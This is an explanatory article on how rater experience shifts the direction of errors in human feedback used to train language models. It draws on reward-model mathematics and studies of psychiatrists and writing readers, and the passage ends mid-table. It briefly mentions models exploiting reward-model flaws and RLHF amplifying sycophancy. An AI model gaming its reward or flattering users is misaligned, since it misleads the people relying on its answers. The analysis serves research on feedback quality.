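# How rater expertise shifts the sign of errors in human feedback

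## How human ratings train a model, and what a signed error is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. These people, called raters, score the answers, label them or pick the better of two. Developers train a second model to predict the raters' judgments, then adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and it is still a standard step in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant.

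Raters differ in experience. Some have practised medicine or graded essays for decades, and others started last week. One might expect the newcomers to be less accurate and leave it at that. But errors also have a direction. If newcomers tend to score too high where veterans score too low (or the reverse), then a developer who changes the mix of raters also changes the direction in which training pushes the model. Three questions follow:

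1. Does experience change the sign of raters' errors?
2. Does the model that developers fit to the ratings learn those errors?
3. Does pooling junior and senior raters remove them?

Much of the evidence on the first question comes from medicine, language testing and research on judgment, where people were checking raters' judgments against outcomes long before chatbot ratings existed.

### From ratings to a reward model

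The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human judgments of its answers and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually a language model with an added layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward.

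Raters give their judgments in two main formats. In a rating, they score one answer, for instance from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). In a comparison, they choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Some early projects let raters express the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers still reduced the result to a binary signal before training. Comparisons are more commonly used for training. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of feedback methods, gives some reasons: comparisons tend to be easier to collect, while reducing a complicated text to one score can be hard and ill-defined, and the scores vary a lot from person to person.

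Developers still use ratings. They can train a reward model to predict the scores directly, as a regression, or turn the ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same dataset and combined them in a reward model that ranked first among more than 140 on a public benchmark in October 2024.

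For comparisons, the usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1 and 88% if it is higher by 2. Training uses the raters' known choices to search for the unknown rewards that make those choices most probable. For each pair, it applies a penalty of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.13 when the chosen answer's reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's and about 2.13 when it is 2 lower.

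This method doesn't require human values to be a single number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation in which the reward stands for whatever aspects of an answer the raters used to judge it. If they judged partly by length, the reward includes length.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change its predictions. If a lenient rater finds every answer 0.6 points better than it is, the leniency applies to both answers in a comparison and cancels. A lean toward answers with some feature, such as length or a confident tone, does not cancel. Such a lean is naturally measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one answer over the other, because under Bradley–Terry the log-odds equal the reward gap. Raters with a lean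 of 0.5 toward longer answers will pick the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time, and a reward model that fits their choices will give the longer answer 0.5 of extra reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives, for an idealised reward model with unlimited data, that the sign of raters' average lean toward agreeable answers determines the direction in which the learned reward shifts.

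In the last step, the language model writes answers to sample prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. On its own, this procedure finds answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that, at the optimum, the trained model's probability of an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty.

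The exponential can amplify a small, consistent lean in the ratings. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the longer one has the spurious 0.5 of extra reward. With τ = 0.25 (a value chosen only for illustration), its odds against the shorter answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7. If raters chose the longer answer 62 times in 100, the model would choose it 88 times in 100. Real training only approximates this optimum, and a stronger penalty would reduce the effect.

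Newer methods change parts of this pipeline. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula, so a bias in the comparisons still reaches the model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes generative reward models, which write a critique of an answer before scoring it. AI systems also now make many of the judgments that people once made. Academic studies find these synthetic comparisons about as useful as human ones, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

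### What a rating is made of

The signed error of a rating is the rating minus a reference value: plus means too high, minus means too low. (What should serve as the reference, whether an outcome, a test result or an agreed judgment, is a choice with consequences of its own.) It helps to split a rating into four parts:

rating = true value + group bias + personal bias + noise

Group bias is the average signed error among raters of the same kind, such as those in their first month. Personal bias is a rater's consistent deviation from that average, as when someone scores everything half a point lower than their colleagues do. Noise is the remaining error, which varies from one judgment to the next with fatigue, distraction or luck.

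Several fields have arrived at some version of this split. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models any panel of judges with a bias common to all judges, a further bias common to those who sit together, each judge's own bias, and noise drawn afresh each time. Group bias covers the first two. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, add the difficulty of the item, since some items mislead nearly everyone. They tested their version on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four raters had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. This is therefore evidence about labelling text in general, not about rating AI answers. Errors varied most from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds), less from rater to rater (0.30) and least from one round of labelling to the next (0.22). Four people are too few to estimate precisely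 how much raters differ, but all three sources of variation were present.

Sources differ on what counts as noise and what counts as bias. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman counts stable differences between judges as noise because, from an organisation's point of view, they make the outcome depend on which judge gets the case. In the equation above, the same differences are personal bias. The distinction matters when one person labels thousands of items, because a personal bias that would average out across a hundred raters then affects every label.

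### What averaging can and cannot do

Suppose n raters from one group score the same answer and someone takes the mean. Leave personal bias out for simplicity, and call the group bias b and the standard deviation of the noise σ. The error of the mean is b plus the average of n independent noise terms. Squaring it and taking the expectation removes the cross term, because the noise is zero on average, and leaves

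expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

With a single rater, the expected squared error is b² + σ², where b is the bias and σ is the noise, so a unit of noise adds as much error as a unit of bias. Kahneman calls this formula "completely trivial" yet extremely important in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Averaging the ratings of n raters divides only the σ² term by n, so with two or more raters, a unit of noise adds less error than a unit of bias.

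In an invented example, an answer's true value is 3.0 on a 5-point scale. Junior raters give it 3.6 on average and senior raters 2.6, so the junior bias is +0.6 and the senior bias is −0.4. Both groups have a σ of 0.8.

| Raters averaged | Noise term (σ²/n) | Junior total (b² = 0.36) | Senior total (b² = 0.16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
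| 64 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

Going from one junior to sixteen cuts the noise term from 0.64 to 0.04. The bias term stays at 0.36 and now makes up nine tenths of the error. Quadrupling the panel again, to 64, reduces the error by another 0.03. Sixteen juniors have a lower error than one senior, but four seniors have an error of 0.32, which no number of juniors can match because their bias term alone is 0.36.

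The large panel also looks more trustworthy than it is. The mean of sixteen junior ratings has a standard error of 0.2, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 3.2 to 4.0 and excludes the true value. Arbuzov computes a similar case for twelve judges with nearly identical training, whose individual biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their ratings cuts the noise to 0.29 of one judge's, but reduces bias only as much as averaging about 1.1 independent judges would. The sixteen juniors even meet the definition of a wise crowd in Davis-Stober's *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), which requires the combined judgment to have a smaller expected squared error than that of a member drawn at random. Their combined rating has an expected squared error of 0.40, against 1.00 for a single junior, although it is still 0.6 too high on average.

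The formula assumes that the noise in each rater's judgments is independent. If a confusing interface or a long shift pushes all the raters' ratings in the same direction on the same day, their noise is no longer independent, and the shared part behaves like bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises this possibility for the ratings that train language models, and cites earlier research in which variation between labels often has structure.

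Biases of this kind can also affect comparisons when different raters score the two answers. Leniency cancels when one rater judges both. But suppose a junior rater scores one answer, a senior rater scores another of equal quality, and a developer builds a pair from the two ratings. The answer the junior rated scores 1.0 higher on average and, with normally distributed noise, wins about four times in five. The reward model is then trained on a comparison that mostly reflects which rater scored which answer.

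### Why the sign needs its own measurement

Accuracy figures don't show the sign of errors. Suppose one group averages 3.5 on the answer above and another averages 2.5, with the same noise. Their expected squared errors are identical, but a regression model would learn to overrate such answers by half a point from the first group's scores and to underrate them by half a point from the second's. Similarly, two groups might each classify 90 of 100 answers correctly, but one group's ten mistakes could all be harmful answers it let through, and the other's could all be harmless answers it flagged. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation errors can distort researchers' estimates even when accuracy and agreement between raters are high.

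The standard way of modelling expertise in RLHF has the same limitation. Liu and colleagues describe how many studies give each rater a reliability parameter β that multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula predicts that a rater with β = 1 will pick an answer whose reward is higher by 2 in 88% of cases, and a rater with β = 0.5 will do so in 73%. Lower reliability moves every prediction closer to 50%. But when two answers are equally good, the gap is zero, so the formula predicts an even split for novices and experts alike. It cannot explain why novices would pick the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time. Models that let the weight on each feature vary with the rater can represent this preference.

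Spread is separate from bias. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, picture teams of five at a shooting range. One team's shots land close together but well off the bull's-eye, so its spread is small and its bias is large. An onlooker could predict where a sixth shot would land. This predictability is the practical difference between bias and noise, because one can correct for a miss whose direction is known in advance.

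Disagreement between raters is the easiest of these quantities to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Kahneman recommends that organisations run a "noise audit", in which interchangeable employees all judge the same cases. At an insurance company, executives expected underwriters' figures to differ by about 10%, but they actually differed by about 55%. Because the audit doesn't compare judgments with a right answer, it can't show whether they are too high or too low. In the worked example, the juniors' and seniors' averages differ by 1.0 and fall on opposite sides of the true value. If the true value were 4.0, both averages would be too low, and if it were 2.0, both would be too high, but the gap between them would still be 1.0.

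## What counts as expertise, and when a difference is an error

A researcher who claims that novices score too high and veterans too low has to decide who counts as a veteran and what the right score was. Researchers make both decisions in very different ways, and either decision can change the sign of the result.

### Six things that go by the name of expertise

In studies of AI-written text, the word "expert" covers a wide range of people. The team behind *RAVEL* (2026), which evaluates language models' writing, hired 36 "experts in writing" who needed only a bachelor's degree, and 23 of them were still working towards a master's or doctorate. The experts in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) were copy-editors and writers with 15 to 30 years of professional experience. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, experts needed relevant qualifications, practice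 in their field and familiarity with language models, and they also trained on example texts. At least six properties are involved:

- years of work in the field
- credentials, such as a degree or licence
- seniority, meaning rank or reputation among colleagues
- practice at rating itself
- training on the rubric, the written guide that defines each score
- self-judged knowledge

A doctor with 20 years in practice may never have scored a chatbot's answer, while a full-time rater with no medical training may have scored thousands of medical answers. Either could count as the junior rater, depending on whether one looks at medical knowledge or rating experience. For this reason, *What is an expert?* (Caley, O'Leary and colleagues, 2013) treats expertise as a system of interacting factors, using biologists who classify species as its example.

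The properties can also fail to predict accuracy. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops with 123 people from medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields, from relative novices to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, the participants privately predicted how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions about their subject. The study measured a person's status by their average rating from peers. Status rose with years of experience in every workshop (correlations of 0.49 to 0.84) and matched self-ratings even more closely (0.68 to 0.94), but it did not correlate significantly with accuracy in any workshop.

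Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, too few to detect a modest relationship between status and accuracy. After participants discussed the questions, higher status went with smaller errors in five of the six workshops, and the correlations averaged about 0.2 in that direction. High-status experts may therefore have a slight advantage, but a much smaller one than they and their peers expected. The accuracy measure for these factual estimates also ignores the direction of errors, so it can't show whether senior people tend to overestimate or underestimate.

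*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports similar results for 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Performance didn't clearly differ by age, title, affiliation or earlier advisory work. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

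Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, avoid the problem by defining expertise through results. An expert has domain-specific knowledge, from experience or training, that leads to "superior, reproducible performance", so a respected astrologer with a consistent method doesn't qualify. On their account, experience produces expertise only if the task is predictable and feedback is quick and clear. Weather forecasting meets both conditions. Clinical psychologists often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and early studies found practising psychologists no better at diagnosis than psychology students.

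Experience can also bias people's estimates in one direction when feedback is poor. Larrick and Feiler describe shop managers who estimate demand from past sales. If stock remains at the end of the month, they see exactly how far they overestimated. If everything sells, they know only that demand was higher than their stock, not by how much. With experience, they develop a negative bias, underestimating demand even when they have training and incentives to be accurate.

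Experience can also change how readily people commit to an answer. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, 47 people compared pictures of bumblebees. Those with more years of experience answered "don't know" more often (a correlation of 0.54), and so gave fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. The sample included few experts, so this is tentative. If the pattern holds, a researcher who discards the "don't know" answers would be comparing how experienced people did on the cases they found easier with how novices did on the full set.

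Even when expertise is clearly defined, other differences between the groups, called confounds, could produce the same gap. People with more years in a field are older and often have more education. Larrick and Feiler cite research in which ageing made people worse at some decision tasks and better at others, including judging their own confidence. Workload can also differ. In Gong, Li and Zhou's *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), journal editors and board members each rated 8 research pitches, while junior researchers rated 14.5 on average.

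Self-selection is harder to deal with. People who do badly at something tend to give it up, so veterans may be better partly because weaker people left. In AI training, the developer may do the selecting. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by their agreement with its researchers, with 75% as a soft cut-off. If a developer keeps applying such a filter, its longest-serving raters will agree with it even if they have learned nothing from experience. Following the same raters over time would help separate learning from selection, which a one-off comparison of juniors and seniors cannot do.

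### What to measure an error against

The other decision is which reference value to use. The four main candidates are a later outcome, a verifiable answer, a consensus of experts, and the rater's own taste.

A later outcome has the advantage that raters usually don't control it. But it may be missing for many cases, and not at random. For example, employers learn how the people they hired performed but not how the rejected candidates would have performed. Forecasts about future events have no outcome yet.

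Some outcomes also consist of other people's judgments. Gong and colleagues reduced 120 published management papers to their research questions and theoretical framing, then asked 48 editors and board members to guess which of four journal tiers each came from. Excluding ties, the majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. But a paper gets into a top journal because editors and reviewers liked it, and the researchers assigned the journals to tiers. An editor who rates a pitch two tiers too low has misjudged where it was published, but not necessarily the idea. Gong and colleagues treat the tier as a proxy for a field's evaluation, not as true quality.

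Errors are easier to identify when the answer can be verified. For example, whether a dose of medicine is within the safe range doesn't depend on the rater's seniority. But raters also judge tone, tact and clarity, which no one can check against a reference.

Expert consensus can serve as the reference for almost any judgement, provided that the experts agree. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three certified examiners grade 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam, using the same official regulation and model answers. The examiners agreed closely on ten. They disagreed only on the other five, which all answered the same question. Where a candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, two examiners gave 6 to 8 points out of 10 and the third gave 1 or 2. The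 regulation doesn't cover this case, so whether the third examiner is about five points too low or the other two are about five points too high depends on whose scores are the reference. The researchers also had 26 language models grade the answers, and 22 landed in or near the majority's range, which enlarges the majority but still leaves the regulation without a rule for such answers.

If the reference is the rater's own taste, as it might be when they rate how much they enjoy a poem, the error is zero unless they misreport what they like. Their ratings can still be noisy, since they may prefer something else tomorrow.

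The choice of reference can decide which group appears wrong. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. People wrote the supportive messages, so the study isn't evidence about rating AI output. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 measures, so they appear too generous when the experts are the reference.

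For nine of the measures, the people seeking support had also rated the messages they received. On six of these, the crowdworkers agreed with them better than the experts did, with a median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11 (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The crowdworkers may therefore have been better judges of whether a message made its recipient feel understood. Kumar and colleagues suggest instead that crowdworkers and support seekers may both inflate their ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar without making either group accurate. They also note that crowdworkers may have put in less effort than experts.

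### What happens when senior raters set the standard

Often the only available reference is what senior raters decided. This makes some conclusions unavoidable before anyone collects data:

1. A rater's signed error is the rating minus the reference value.
2. The reference value for each answer is the senior raters' average rating.
3. The seniors' average signed error is therefore zero on every answer, whatever they said.
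4. Any difference between the groups' averages therefore counts entirely as junior bias.
5. So the comparison cannot show that seniors are biased, or that juniors and seniors err in opposite directions.

In the previous section's invented example, juniors average 3.6 and seniors 2.6. If the true value is 3.0, their biases are +0.6 and −0.4. Measured against the seniors' average, the biases become +1.0 and 0, which gives the juniors' bias the right sign but exaggerates its size. If the true value is 4.0, both groups rate too low, but the juniors' measured bias is still +1.0, which has the wrong sign.

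Comparing each senior with the average of the other seniors allows individual seniors to have errors, but those errors still average exactly zero across the group.

Using everyone's average as the reference misleads in a different way. With equal numbers in each group, the reference is 3.1, so the juniors' error is +0.5 and the seniors' is −0.5. The two groups would seem to fall on either side of the true value even if it were 2.0 or 4.0, because any reference between two groups' averages gives their errors opposite signs. Statistical estimates of severity that centre on the average rater have the same problem. This is serious for anyone asking whether experience flips the sign of errors, because the method would produce the flip by itself.

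The best reply to the circularity argument is a defense of step 2. Nobody objects when a laboratory checks a thermometer against melting ice and boiling water and then trusts it at other temperatures. Similarly, senior raters might be chosen because they do better on cases with known answers, and then set the standard where answers are unknown. Burgman and colleagues support the testing part of this proposal. They conclude that each workshop had someone who was consistently accurate, but that only a test could identify that person.

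This is a good reply where such tests exist, provided the test cases resemble the real ones and the results show the direction of errors as well as accuracy. But once a researcher has those results, they can measure the seniors' bias and subtract it, and the seniors' error is no longer zero by definition. The reply depends on an outside reference, so it doesn't help with judgments of empathy or tone if none exists.

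Another common defence is that seniors agree with each other more than juniors do, but low spread doesn't rule out a shared bias.

### When a preference can be mistaken

When lay raters, people without professional training in the subject, prefer a different answer from professionals, they might be wrong, or they might just want something different. Coyne argues that which of these is true depends on what the developer is using raters for, and distinguishes three roles.

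Under *extension*, raters try to choose as the system's designers would. The InstructGPT researchers, for example, wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Under *evidence*, raters help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under *authority*, a representative group of people decides how the system should behave, and its decision gives the designers a reason to act even if they disagree.

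| Role of the raters | Reference value | Can a lay preference be mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would choose | Yes, if the designers would choose otherwise |
| Evidence about facts | The fact | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | The range of views in that community | A guess about others' views can be. A sincere report of one's own view can't, though the pool may be unrepresentative |
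| Authority | None apart from the group's decision | No, as long as it is a reasonable answer to the question |

Coyne matches these roles to tasks. Raters provide evidence about facts when they judge whether a dose is correct, and evidence about a community's views when they judge whether a song lyric is offensive. Extension fits judgments about a chatbot's tone, because tone is mostly for the designers to decide. Authority fits decisions about whether the chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy.

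Most comparisons involve several qualities at once. Suppose lay raters prefer a warm answer about a drug and pharmacists prefer a blunt one. If the warm answer gives the wrong dose, the lay raters have missed a factual error. If both doses are right, the pharmacists' training gives them no special authority on warmth. A single "which is better?" label doesn't distinguish the two cases, so Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments for separate qualities. His argument is philosophical, and he presents no data on how raters respond to different instructions.

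Instructions often don't specify whose view raters should report. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have read this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own opinion. If new raters report what they like while veterans have learned to predict what the company wants, their ratings will differ even if both groups do their version of the task perfectly.

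### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) provide a test of these distinctions on ratings of AI output. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with mental health problems and had four language models answer each one. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric and discussing their differences. They then scored all 360 answers, without knowing which model had written them, on a five-point scale for eight factors, two about harm and six about quality.

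The psychiatrists had credentials, clinical experience and training on the rubric, but still disagreed widely. Only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the answers. Much of the disagreement had a consistent direction. Rater A gave a higher score than Rater C in 52% of comparisons, a lower score in 15%, and the same score in the rest.

The largest gap was on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer stated the AI's limits and advised professional help when needed. Rater A averaged 3.82 and Rater C averaged 2.13. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. In interviews, Rater C reported giving high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A required only that an answer not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help.

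Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that calibration could not settle. However, the rubric gives Rater C some support because it requires a "clear role statement" for a 4. If the raters' job was to extend the designers' judgment, the designers could have said whether a referral counts as such a statement, and at least one psychiatrist would then have been in error. If the job was to provide evidence about what helps patients, the reference would be what users did next, which nobody observed. Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Without a reference, the 1.69 points show only a difference in severity between two raters, and neither rater can be assigned a signed error.

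Disagreement, measured as the average distance of the scores from their mean, also varied with the type of risk. It was highest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602 points), followed closely by those about suicidal thoughts (0.598), then self-harm (0.566). It was lowest for answers about ADHD (0.461). The researchers nevertheless name suicide and self-harm as the most divisive subjects. The six individual answers with the most disagreement did all concern suicide or self-harm.

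The harm ratings need care. Jafari and colleagues describe Rater C as seeing the most potential harm, because Rater C gave the highest harm scores. But in the rubric, which the psychiatrists saw next to every answer, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If they followed it, the strictest rater on quality was the most lenient on harm. This would also mean that the overall averages (4.19 for A, 3.76 for B and 3.64 for C) understate how strict Rater C was on quality. Separating the two kinds of factor and ordering the psychiatrists by experience gives:

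| Rater | Years of clinical experience | Average on six quality factors | Average on two harm factors (5 = no harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| C | 8 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| B | 13 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

Neither column rises or falls steadily with experience. Comparing A with B would suggest that experience makes psychiatrists stricter about quality, while comparing C with B would suggest the opposite. Three people are far too few to estimate the effect of experience, and these three also differed in specialty, work setting and approach to therapy.

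## Judgments of quality

In a much larger comparison than that of the three psychiatrists, trained and untrained readers of literary writing tended to judge the same texts in opposite ways.

### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked AI models and 28 writers to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers came from leading American creative writing programmes, and nearly all held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree. For each task they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of the scene, and wrote up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

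The researchers paired each human excerpt with an AI excerpt on the same scene and asked readers which was better written, without revealing who or what had written either. In a separate task, readers saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to its style. Two groups did both tasks: the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited through the site Prolific.

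In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, then paired the resulting models' excerpts with the same human-written ones. The two rounds produced 10,920 judgments.

In the first round, MFA readers favoured the human text for writing quality, with an odds ratio of 0.13, while general readers favoured the AI text, with an odds ratio of 1.82 (values above 1 favour the AI text). After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the AI text, with odds ratios of 1.87 among MFA readers and 5.42 among general readers.

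These odds ratios are easy to misread. An odds of 0.13 would normally mean that readers chose the AI text 12% of the time, but the MFA readers chose it 27% of the time. The difference comes from how the researchers laid out their data:

1. Each judgment fills two rows, one for the AI excerpt and one for the human excerpt, and each row records whether the reader chose that excerpt.
2. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds in the AI rows are p/(1 − p).
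3. The odds in the human rows are the reverse, (1 − p)/p.
4. The odds ratio divides the first by the second, which gives [p/(1 − p)]².
5. Therefore p = √OR / (1 + √OR).

For the MFA readers, the odds ratio before rounding is 0.133. Its square root is 0.365, and 0.365/1.365 is 27%. Half the logarithm of the odds ratio measures the preference for AI text, in the same log-odds units as a Bradley–Terry reward.

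| Task and AI text | Readers | Odds ratio | AI text chosen | Tilt toward AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | MFA | 0.13 | 27% | −1.01 |
| Quality, prompted | General | 1.82 | 57% | +0.30 |
| Quality, fine-tuned | MFA | 1.87 | 58% | +0.31 |
| Quality, fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | +0.85 |
| Style, prompted | MFA | 0.16 | 28% | −0.93 |
| Style, prompted | General | 1.06 | 51% | +0.03 |
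| Style, fine-tuned | MFA | 8.16 | 74% | +1.05 |
| Style, fine-tuned | General | 16.65 | 80% | +1.41 |

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the MFA readers as having a "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing in the first round, but these readers chose the human text a little under three times as often as the AI text. That is still a strong preference. The 95% intervals for how often readers chose the AI text are 20% to 35% for MFA readers and 55% to 59% for general readers, so the reversal between the groups is well outside the margin of error.

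The averages combine models with different results. MFA readers chose Claude's excerpts over human ones 43% of the time, which is statistically compatible with an even split, but chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time each. General readers chose GPT-4o's 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%. General readers' choices would rank GPT-4o narrowly first, while MFA readers' choices would rank it joint last with Gemini. These rankings are indirect because each model was compared with different human excerpts.

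All of these models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how readers would judge newer ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz for general readers that *The New York Times* ran in March 2026. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI-written passages.

None of these figures is a signed error, because writing quality has no reference value here. The human excerpts were also written by people with the same training as the MFA readers, who may have recognised and favoured habits from their own workshops. But any such bias can't have been very strong, since the same readers preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to their colleagues'.

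### Low agreement and a consistent lean

General readers hardly agreed with each other about quality. Their Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.08 for prompted text and 0.12 for fine-tuned text. For MFA readers, it was 0.41 and 0.67, respectively.

The general readers' choices split 57 to 43 over 2,850 judgments and 70 to 30 over another 1,890, whereas random choices would have split evenly. A group can have a consistent preference even when its judgments are very noisy or its members' tastes vary widely.

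Effort could explain part of the difference in agreement. MFA readers earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. However, the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write the explanations required of every reader.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a smaller version of the experiment with the same 28 writers and 131 lay judges. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of prompted pairs and lay judges in 44.0%. These percentages aren't comparable with the 73% of individual MFA choices above because they count majority verdicts, from three experts or five lay judges per pair. Counting a two-to-one vote for the human excerpt as a full win tends to push the percentages away from 50%.

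The smaller experiment also found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, when experts preferred the AI text in 62.2% of pairs and lay judges in 68.9%. The difference was clear with 516 general readers. An experiment of the smaller experiment's size can easily miss a gap of half a unit of log-odds between experts and novices. This matters for the medical studies below, where the groups are far smaller.

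The "experts" were also young, between 25 and 35. Most were still completing their courses, though all had taught undergraduates and many had published fiction. The comparison therefore concerns training and practice in writing more than long experience, and it doesn't show how an editor with 30 years in publishing would have chosen.

### Clichés and other signs of AI writing

Readers' written explanations suggest what they were responding to. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges praised texts that flowed well and were organized and easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying what made it so. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79) and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's voice, whether a character's motives were believable and whether a metaphor was warranted. They also criticized passages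 that explained too much.

One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for long sentences. Someone who knows Wallace would count their length in the imitation's favour, at least on style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to measure the features that put the MFA readers off. They ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Moving from a Pangram score of 0 to 1 divided MFA readers' odds of choosing an excerpt for its quality by about 7.5, but multiplied general readers' odds by about 1.8.

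The two factors are almost exactly what the original odds ratios imply. Pangram separates AI text from human text nearly perfectly, so its score is little more than another label for who wrote the text. The factors therefore don't show that trained writers dislike whatever Pangram detects. MFA readers could have disliked anything that distinguished AI text from human text, and the result would have looked the same.

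Claude 4.1 Opus listed possible clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers separately reviewed the lists, keeping only the phrases both considered clichés. Cliché density, the share of an excerpt's words that fell within these phrases, statistically accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the MFA readers' choices. Together with two other features, it accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for 1.3% of the link, which is indistinguishable from zero.

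So clichés were probably one reason for the MFA readers' dislike, but the researchers' measurements leave roughly three quarters of the effect unexplained. The figures after fine-tuning also come from very little data, since Pangram flagged only about one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts. The fine-tuned text differed in other ways too, because it was closer to the author's style and the researchers had GPT-4o correct its grammar and logical slips. A direct test would remove the clichés from half the prompted excerpts, change nothing else and have both groups judge the excerpts again.

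### Experience as a change of weights

A simple model can explain how the same training makes people harsher on one text and more generous to another. Suppose that raters notice certain features of a text, or cues, and add them up:

rating = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + noise

Here x₁ might be how clear the text is and x₂ how original, and each w is the weight that a rater gives to that cue. If the reference value combines the same features with weights v₁, v₂ and so on, then subtracting it gives

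signed error = (w₁ − v₁)x₁ + (w₂ − v₂)x₂ + … + noise

Experience changes how much weight raters give to each feature of an item. It may also change which features they notice, since a phrase is a cliché only to someone who has seen it many times. In either case, the sign of the error depends on the item's features as well as on the rater.

In an invented example, the reference value weights clarity and originality equally. Junior raters give clarity 80% of the weight, and senior raters give it 30%.

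| Answer | Clarity | Originality | Reference value | Junior rating (error) | Senior rating (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth but stale | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.4 (+0.9) | 2.9 (−0.6) |
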